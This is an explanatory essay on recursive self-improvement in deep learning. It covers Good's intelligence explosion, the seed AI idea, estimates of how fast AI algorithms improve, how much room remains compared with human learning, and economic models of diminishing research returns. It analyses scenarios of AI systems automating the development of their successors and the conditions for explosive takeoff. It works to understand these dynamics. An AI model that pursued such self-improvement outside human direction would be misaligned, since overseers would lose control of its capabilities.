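# Recursive self-improvement in deep learning: the room for improvement and the limits set by experiments

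## What self-improvement means for a deep-learning system

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to research that yields better AI systems, which then contribute more. Some authors reserve the term for the extreme case, where AI systems do all of this research. Nearly every leading AI system today uses deep learning, and how engineers build a deep-learning model largely determines what such a system could improve about itself or its successors.

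### Making a model

A deep-learning model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they start out random. Engineers first choose an architecture, which is the pattern in which the calculation combines its inputs, layer after layer. They then gather data (for a language model, trillions of words of text and code) and start a training run. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program computes how far off the prediction was, and an optimisation procedure nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The average error that remains is the model's loss.

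At this point the model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Developers then evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

Engineers have to test a deep-learning model to find out what it can do, because they cannot read its abilities off its weights. A competent programmer can follow the code that defines the architecture and runs the training, but the model's abilities are stored in the weights, which are numbers set by training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, can trace some of the mechanisms. But no engineer can find the part of a large model that does algebra and improve it directly.

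### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good described a self-improving machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything again (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

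The word "unquestionably" is the weak point. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small, the design could take a long time, or the next design could be harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a mechanism for Good's outline. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and think he may have coined it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on what he called seed AI. The *Seed AI* reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes a seed AI as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting.

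Yudkowsky later used the example of an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming task, but if the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and approach the next problem with a better mind. He expressed the difference in two equations. A fixed optimiser adds improvements at a constant rate, so progress follows *y = mt*. When the improvements feed back into the optimiser, the rate depends on the level already reached, *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is the exponential *e^(mt)*. Starting from 1 with *m* at 0.1 a month, the constant process reaches 7 after five years and the compounding one about 403. Yudkowsky expected real cases to be more extreme than this exponential. He argued that a self-improving process should either stall or grow explosively, because only a very exact law of diminishing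 returns would keep it in between.

### How much of the picture survives deep learning

A LessWrong writer who posts as DragonGod argued in 2023 that the idea of a self-improving seed AI mostly does not carry over to deep learning. A seed AI has to understand its own source code and be able to rewrite it. A large neural network is hard to understand or rewrite in this way, because training finds its weights by something closer to search than to design. The weights therefore lack the separate parts with known functions that make ordinary software easy to modify. DragonGod did expect a feedback loop in which AI systems help produce more capable successors. That loop would be more expensive, because each round requires another training run, whereas a seed AI would only have to edit its code and restart.

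The post went further and argued that even a machine that could rewrite itself would gain less than Yudkowsky imagined, because the returns to thinking diminish for mathematical reasons. For example, any method of sorting a list by comparing pairs of items needs a known minimum number of comparisons. DragonGod suspected that intelligence has similar limits, and pointed to scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's loss and its size, data and compute. Loss falls as a power of compute. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and lowering it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute again. DragonGod, who disclaimed any technical grasp of machine learning, concluded that people who had expected a sudden takeoff because of self-rewriting code should now consider it much less likely.

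In the comments, one reader objected that a deep-learning system does have source code, which defines the architecture, collects the data, runs the training and puts the finished network to use. The weights are more like a compiled program, which programmers rarely edit by hand. An AI system could work on all four kinds of code without understanding any of the weights. DragonGod answered that no such change would alter the unfavourable scaling of intelligence with compute.

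That answer still allows for large gains. As another commenter observed, over a short stretch many constant-factor gains together can look just as good as a change in the underlying law. A recipe that reached every level of loss with a thousandth of the compute would transform the field without changing the exponent. A reviewer of the draft added that scaling laws describe the accuracy of single predictions, whereas research consists of long chains of steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 90 per cent. Small gains in loss can therefore correspond to large gains in useful work. The limiting behaviour may also be the wrong thing to ask about. A participant in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current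 ML*, a related LessWrong discussion, thought that returns almost certainly vary with scale, and that their behaviour around present and near-future models is what matters.

Other replies supported DragonGod's point about cost. Another reviewer noted that almost every known way for a deep-learning system to improve itself involves training something, so the compute available for training would determine how fast it improves. One commenter sketched a workable loop in which AI systems propose new designs, a test suite scores them, and the best designs propose the next batch. He estimated that each trial would cost more than $2 million and that the loop would need several thousand trials. Three thousand trials would cost more than $6 billion. Those figures were rough guesses about the models of the time, but every idea tested in such a loop costs money, and the seed AI story did not account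 for that cost.

The half of the post about editing one's own mind has held up well, but the argument in the half about ultimate limits does not fully support its conclusion. The research process that produces the next model can still improve. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, distinguishes this from what today's "self-improving" agents mostly do, which is refine their own prompts, tools and stored notes. Recursive self-improvement in the fuller sense would change the data, architecture, training methods and evaluation to produce a stronger successor. The word "self" is loose here, because the model that does the research stays the same and the improvement appears in a different model, trained later by people or by an AI system.

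### Putting a number on a better recipe

Researchers measure the value of a better recipe by comparing it with more hardware. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in operations or in chip time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

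Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and successive gains in efficiency multiply. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, 25 units will train an equally intelligent model, or 100 units will train a model that would previously have taken 400.

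Estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary widely, partly because they depend on the target. Cunningham and colleagues report that the cost of matching the training loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites about 3 times a year for image recognition since 2012 and about 6 times a year for modern models across many benchmarks. Over seven years, growth of 6 times a year compounds to a factor of 280,000, compared with 700 for matching GPT-2. GPT-2's loss is now a modest target, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would include what models can do after training and how the gains vary with the size of the run.

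Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors for AI worldwide: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If the hardware stays fixed, only the factor for algorithms remains, which is a little under half of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. A self-improvement loop that runs purely through software can act only on that factor.

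Effective compute is an input, so capability needs a separate measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Models are tested on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to tell new models apart. The method therefore estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, using the benchmarks that models have in common to link their scores. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the index but warn that it has flaws, as does the other common measure, the length of task that a model can complete.

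Measured growth in capability depends on the unit chosen. An index score has no natural zero, so a ten-point gain cannot be converted into a percentage gain in capability. Genewein and colleagues describe two ends of the range of possible relationships between capability and effective compute. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Nobody knows where the actual relationship falls between these two.

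### Four things that people confuse

Cunningham and colleagues found the phrase "recursive self-improvement" so inconsistent in use that they set it aside and defined four narrower notions.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs, as happens with most technologies. *R&D automatability* is the point at which AI can autonomously improve technology at least as well as human researchers can, at the same cost. The term refers to ability, so a company could pass that point and still keep its researchers because of regulation or slow organisational change. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

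A numerical example helps distinguish acceleration from explosion. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles over the first 12 months, with the human workforce and the stock of chips held fixed. The cases differ in how long later doublings take.

| Months that successive doublings take | Time to ten doublings | What kind of growth it is |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 27 … (each 1.5 times the last) | about 113 years | slowing |
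| 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years | steady exponential |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 … (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 …) | about 35 months | self-sustaining acceleration, finite at every date |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … (each half the last) | just under 24 months | intelligence explosion, infinite at month 24 |

Progress in the third row keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity, because the doubling times add up without limit. Only the last row, where growth is hyperbolic, is an explosion in the strict sense. Genewein and colleagues point out that people now use "singularity" for any very fast takeoff, whether or not the curve has a mathematical singularity. They also expect friction to bend any real curve into an S shape long before infinity. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a temporary acceleration that ends when a scarce input starts to limit progress, and would count even that as notable.

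Sources differ on how much automation "recursive self-improvement" requires. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention, and uses "AI R&D automation" when people delegate a growing part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, likewise applies the term to a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says the company has not reached that point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires only that a system improve its own architecture, training or code and use the better version to improve further. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key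 input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron or railways carried the rails for more railways. In strong recursion, which the essay says has never happened, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor.

None of these usages settles how fast anything goes, which is easiest to see from cases.

A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into machine instructions. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so that it can compile itself. Suppose a new version produces programs that run in 20 per cent less time. The old compiler builds the new one, which therefore still runs at the old speed and takes 100 seconds to compile its own source. The resulting copy does the same job in 80 seconds. When that copy compiles the source again, it produces an identical copy, which also takes 80 seconds.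 The feedback loop stops after one turn because running faster doesn't make the compiler produce better code. Closing the loop was never the hard part. A commenter in *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, another LessWrong discussion, makes the related point that a programmer with a big enough machine could have written a program in the 1970s that searches for better programs and counts the search itself among its tasks.

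The next case, a laboratory whose code comes mostly from AI, already exists. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code. The feedback loop is clear, and it offers more room for improvement than the compiler's because a better model can contribute better work. But writing code is only part of research, and AISI observes that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a project's time and AI cuts this to zero, the project runs about 1.7 times as fast, and further gains in coding do not speed it up any more. Faster progress at such a laboratory would not show self-sustaining acceleration either, since that requires outside inputs to stay constant. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that every leading laboratory has enormously expanded the compute it uses to run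 models, and that much of the research work now depends on that compute.

Last, imagine a laboratory with no human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research its AI systems can do, but the next doubling takes three times as much research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes one and a half times as long as the last, as in the top row of the table. By AISI's usage this is full recursive self-improvement, yet progress slows down. Good's inference fails here even though all his premises could be true. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop can prevent the explosion. Whether real returns fall this steeply is an empirical question.

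The dispute about deep learning stems largely from the field's weak theory, which cannot reliably predict before training how well a new architecture or data mixture will work. To those who expect a fast self-improvement loop, this suggests that much remains undiscovered. Researchers have found large gains by trial and error, mostly through many small changes that add up, as Genewein and colleagues note, and nothing indicates that they are near the best recipe. Sceptics argue that if nobody can work out the answer in advance, an AI researcher has to run the experiment just as a human does, and thinking faster does not speed up the chips. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records that experts at a July 2025 workshop could not agree on how far the automation of AI research might go. Both inferences from weak theory are reasonable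 but incomplete, and they support opposite conclusions, so the outcome depends on how large the undiscovered gains are and how much experimentation it takes to find them.

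## How much better AI software could become on the same hardware

Headroom is the gap between today's AI software and the best software that the same hardware could run. Researchers usually express it as a ratio of training compute. If the best possible training recipe could reach today's level of capability with a thousandth of the compute, the headroom is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Headroom must have a limit. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by pointing out that no software could make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert.

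How much AI software can improve on the same hardware is a separate question from how fast it improves. If there is room for efficiency to rise by three orders of magnitude, reaching that limit would take a little over six years if efficiency triples each year, and three years if it grows tenfold each year. AI systems that speed up their own research can reach the limit sooner but cannot raise it, so an acceleration that comes purely from software has to end there.

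A method that gives the same capability for less compute does not always give more capability for the same compute. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3 per cent of its training compute. But copying a large model does not by itself make a small model surpass it. Smaller models still help a research loop, because more of them fit on the same chips, but building a more capable successor requires methods that get more capability from the same compute.

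Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a hypothetical agent that achieves the best average performance across all computable tasks and so sets the upper limit on any learner's data efficiency. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the theory does not establish how close a given stock of chips could come. The case that software could still improve greatly therefore rests on the size of past gains, the efficiency of human learning, and the claim that researchers have explored few of the possible recipes.

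### What past gains measure

Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote, without citing a source, that the cost of matching GPT-2's training loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Published rates of improvement range from about 2.5 times a year to more than twenty times that, mainly because they measure different things.

The usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given accuracy by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their accuracy at predicting standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model and more training data, and this effect grows each year. They found that the compute needed halved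 about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes gains from post-training.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured progress by useful work instead. They used the time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to see how the horizon grows with training compute alone, since models in the same family share a recipe. They estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, using that relationship and a model of how research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues treat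 this as a rate for the entire stack, including post-training. Epoch AI classes it as mostly pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute that post-training uses.

Estimates based on newer models and broader tests are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, reports a gain of about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, among the models with the best algorithms of their day. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, counting post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, though he says he might give a different number on another day. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year over 2023–2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which follows the models that reached each level of capability with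 the least training compute so far. It measures the speed of catching up with a level that another model has already reached, which is where distillation helps most.

A spread this wide is a reason to distrust the methods, as Ho does. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but rely on other assumptions. One of Ho's earlier papers assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date, and he reports a criticism that this could make the estimated rate up to nine times the true rate.

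All these estimates still put the improvement in software at several-fold a year. The more damaging objection is that most of the gain may have come from one change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations one at a time. They attribute 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at the training compute of 2023, to the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Of a total gain of 20,000-fold, the switch accounts for about 1,250-fold and everything else for 16-fold. Most of the remainder came from a single correction to the balance between model size and data. Both gains grow with the size of the training run, so part of the apparent yearly progress reflects bigger runs.

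*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, takes this argument further. It estimates that, excluding the Transformer and its correct settings, all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. The largest gain, two- to threefold, comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Five other well-known changes together give less than 1.5-fold, and the estimate includes another twofold for tricks that nobody has itemised. The writer acknowledges never having trained a language model, and several of the figures are guesses.

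The post uses nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, to test its account. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times the $73 it costs to train nanochat. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and engineering optimisations 2.5. The last three, which make up software's share, multiply to a 100-fold improvement over seven years, or just under 2 times a year.

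Better mathematics and cleaner training text both improve results on the same hardware, so both count toward the room for improvement. But if most of a decade's progress came from two discoveries, extrapolation is less reliable, because past progress is then weak evidence of when a third will arrive, or whether one will.

Even a long and steady record of improvement would leave the limit unknown. Software for linear programming, a standard method for planning problems such as delivery routes, is an example. According to a study cited by Ho and colleagues, successive versions of one program became over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. That is about 2.7 times a year, close to the reference rate for language models. A later study compared programs from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found a ninefold gain from algorithms, or 12 per cent a year. This slowdown could not have been predicted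 from the early rate, which, if extended for another 19 years, would have implied a gain of about 140 million times. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different tests and the newer programs also solve problems that the older ones could not.

### The comparison with human learning

Forethought counts one data point per second of human life, or about a billion in thirty years, while developers train language models on trillions of words. A second of sight and sound carries more information than a word, so the true gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, but it is still large. This gap supports the argument that AI software must have at least that much room to improve, because human brains show that far more efficient learning is possible. The argument does not depend on past trends.

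Forethought uses this to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits, starting from a future system that can fully automate AI research. It takes the compute a brain uses in a lifetime of learning to be about 10²⁴ operations. It assumes that the future system will take 10²⁸ operations to train and, once trained, will work as efficiently as a human expert. The system's training would therefore be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. Forethought calls this "a very toy calculation" and widens the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

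The second half of the estimate concerns how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. Forethought lists seven sources of further improvement and gives a range for each.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| More data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 | A scaling law for language models, applied to the brain |
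| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 | An expert spends at most 8 hours a day learning the subject |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Judgement |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Judgement; brain signals are slow and learning is local |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | Differences in ability between people |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Judgement; evolution searches blindly |
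| Direct exchange of internal states between copies | 3 to 10 | Judgement; people have to coordinate through language |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000 and the high ends to about 10¹⁴, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude, because 14 seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between the future system and a human learner gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so it treats this total as equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. It then uses that range in a simulation of how fast progress could become. The recent pace includes growth in hardware. If software improved threefold a year on fixed chips, the same improvement would take about 13 to 34 years.

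The largest single factor is data per connection. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that language models use compute most efficiently when trained on about 20 words or word-pieces for each connection, or weight. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections and sees 10⁹ data points, far too few by that rule, so a smaller network with more experience should reach the same performance with less compute. The Chinchilla formula gives a reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought concedes that the brain may follow a completely different law.

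The other six factors are mostly guesses. Forethought assumes that each gives at least a threefold improvement. If none of them gave any, the bottom of the range for improvement on human learning would drop from about 7,000 to 10. Forethought acknowledges that this part of the study involves "a fair amount of guesswork", and that efficiency gains of the size it projects would far exceed any on record. The largest it found was a hundredfold gain over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

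The gap between AI and the brain can also be challenged. A neural network's weights start out as random numbers, whereas evolution shaped the structure of a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the figure of 10²⁴ operations includes none of that search. Evolution also developed the brain's learning method together with its hardware. Forethought points out that a software-only improvement process could not do the same, because it would have to find methods that suit existing chips, with constraints such as the speed of access to memory. The brain therefore proves that efficient learning is possible on its own hardware, but how much of that efficiency could be achieved on today's processors is an open question.

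The room for improvement also depends on the starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. If a system trained at that scale could automate AI research, the gap to human learning would be two orders of magnitude instead of four. But a version of Forethought's model that starts from the software of 2025 allows three more orders of magnitude of improvement, for a total of 9 to 19, because it includes the gains that researchers will make before the fully automated system exists.

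I put little weight on the upper half of Forethought's range. The lower half seems plausible because it depends on only a modest part of the list and some of the gap to the brain.

### How much anyone has explored

There are so many possible architectures, data mixtures and training methods that researchers have certainly tried only a tiny fraction of them, but nearly all the untried recipes are surely worse than the current ones. Showing that AI software could become much better on the same hardware therefore requires evidence that good recipes remain unfound.

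Developers had a basic training setting far wrong for years, so other settings may be wrong too. Before the Chinchilla study, they followed a rule that made their models too large for the data they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that the corrected rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a less encouraging explanation: the error made little difference until training runs became very large, finding it required many expensive runs, and researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter.

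Another way to test for room for improvement is to rebuild an old system with new methods. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy repeated the work in 2022 with a network of the same size and reduced the error rate by 60 per cent by modernising the training methods. This is good evidence that even leading researchers can overlook a great deal of room for improvement. The test works only in hindsight, though, because today's models cannot be rebuilt with methods that do not yet exist.

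Laboratories' agreement on a standard design is harder to interpret. Ho finds that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not look very different as algorithms. The field may have settled on the Transformer because it is close to the best design for current chips, or because refining a working recipe is less risky than starting again. Better evidence would come from greatly increasing search effort on fixed hardware and seeing whether it kept finding big improvements outside the standard design. If it found only small refinements, the sceptics would have the better case.

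*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shares this scepticism. It contrasts the view that machine-learning researchers quickly come close to the best possible efficiency for a given task, data and hardware with the view that thousands of person-years of work would uncover orders-of-magnitude improvements. The post favours the first view and treats the history of language models as weak support for it. It also predicts that a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models and need very little compute. These positions are compatible because researchers can be near the efficiency limit of one approach while another approach has a much higher limit, and the history of the Transformer cannot show how high that other limit is.

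Ho objects that if large improvements at fixed training compute were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them. Josephson gives a possible answer in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, arguing that the changes that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover. That would explain why good recipes remain unfound, but it would also make them hard to find with a fixed stock of chips. The weakest argument for large headroom is that many possible improvements remain unexplored, because it rests mostly on not knowing what exploring them would show.

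### Ceilings differ from part to part

AI software has many parts that can improve separately, and engineers can calculate the limits of some of them. A single figure for how much the software could improve doesn't show these differences.

A kernel is low-level code that carries out a calculation on the chip, and it cannot run faster than the chip's peak speed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel runs at 50 per cent of that peak, so perfect code could at most double its speed. Number formats have a similar limit. Engineers save compute by storing weights with fewer binary digits, or bits, but a weight that now takes 8 bits cannot go below 1.

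Engineers must retune these parts for each new chip or larger cluster, so the work never ends and can look like open-ended progress. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements gave about a 4-fold gain a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this guess may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60. That is a 1.5-fold improvement on the new cluster, but the chips run no more efficiently than they did before the purchase, and the added chips already account for the extra output.

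Researchers know of no nearby limit to improvements in architecture, data and learning methods. Large gains are therefore possible but not guaranteed, because there may be a nearby limit that no one has found.

How much a low limit on one part's improvement matters depends on how the gains from different parts combine. Some gains multiply. If a faster kernel halves the time each operation takes and better data cuts the number of operations tenfold, training takes a twentieth of the time. Even after the kernel reaches its limit, better data can keep reducing training time.

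In other cases, the compute used by each step adds up, so the step that does not improve limits the total gain. In reinforcement learning, for example, the system uses compute to generate attempts at tasks and then more compute to update the weights. Suppose each step uses 50 units, for a total of 100. If AI researchers find a way to generate attempts with 1/100 of the compute, that step falls to 0.5 units and the total to 50.5, which makes the whole process only 1.98 times as efficient. Even if generating attempts took no compute, the process would be only twice as efficient.

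Most of the benefit comes early. The first doubling of the efficiency of attempts cuts the total from 100 to 75 units, which raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent. The second doubling adds 20 per cent, the third 11 and the fourth 6. Economists describe this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1 per cent change in an input. At the start, making attempts 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After the 100-fold improvement, the same 1 per cent gain raises it by about 0.01 per cent.

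In a self-improvement loop, this pattern produces what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI systems improve the step they are good at, which raises overall efficiency and makes the next systems more capable, so they improve that step faster still. For a while, progress can meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. But as the improved step shrinks to a small share of the cost, improving it further hardly changes overall efficiency, so the next systems are hardly more capable and progress slows. A limit on how far the step can be improved has the same effect. If AI systems took kernels from 50 to 100 per cent of peak speed in one month, efficiency would double that month, a rate of about 4,000-fold a year, but kernels would contribute no further gains.

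Spurts of this kind are likely because AI systems will be better at improving some parts than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making a trained model run faster, and to help less with architectures, where checking takes far more. The parts that AI systems can improve most easily may therefore include several with the least room for improvement. A stalled spurt can restart if AI systems learn to improve the lagging part too. In the reinforcement-learning example, a 100-fold cut in the compute needed to update the weights would reduce the total from 50.5 units to 1.

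## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find

Progress in AI software could speed up or slow down before it reaches any limit. Better software can do more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Economists modeled the balance between these two effects long before deep learning, and most studies of recursive self-improvement adapt their model.

### The Jones model

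The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI software. One common form of the equation is

*dA/dt = a × R^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *dA/dt* is how fast it rises, *R* is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and *a* is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g = a × R^λ × A^(−β)*, which is easier to interpret.

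The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.6, they make 52 per cent more, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team achieves half its earlier growth rate once efficiency has risen fourfold. If β is zero, past discoveries don't affect the growth rate.

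Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate while people do the research. The growth in effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

*r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R*

The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is the returns to research: the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, so research effort that grows by 1 per cent a month sustains efficiency growth of 1.2 per cent a month.

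A high *r* does not cause acceleration while people do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites estimates of *r* of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those chips improved quickly, but people designed each new generation, so faster chips did not automatically lead to more chip research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

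### When AI software does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort is proportional to efficiency. Replacing *R* with *A* in the growth equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. Growth therefore speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. This can happen even while ideas get harder to find, provided that the difficulty grows more slowly than the AI workforce's output.

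Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of *2^(λ−β)*, so the next doubling takes *2^(β−λ)* times as long. Because β equals λ/*r*, this second factor equals *2^(λ(1/r−1))*. When λ is 1, it is 0.89 for an *r* of 1.2 and 1.19 for an *r* of 0.8. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 100 days. It includes a λ of 0.3, close to the central value in Forethought's later work, which allows for duplicated effort and for the experiments that research needs.

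| *r* | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 628 days | 917 days |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 860 days | about 8 years |
| 1 | any | 1.00 | 1,000 days | no finite time |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1,278 days | no finite time |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 | 2,461 days | no finite time |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first one, because the series 1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + … adds up to 9.2. The first thirty doublings raise efficiency a billionfold and take 888 days, which leaves 29 days for all the rest. Infinitely many doublings would require unlimited headroom, so *r* must fall below 1 at some point. If the headroom is six orders of magnitude, the low end of Forethought's range, there is room for only 20 doublings, and the process in the first row would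 complete them by day 826. An *r* above 1 therefore predicts a temporary acceleration. It predicts an intelligence explosion in the strict sense only if *r* never falls, which is impossible.

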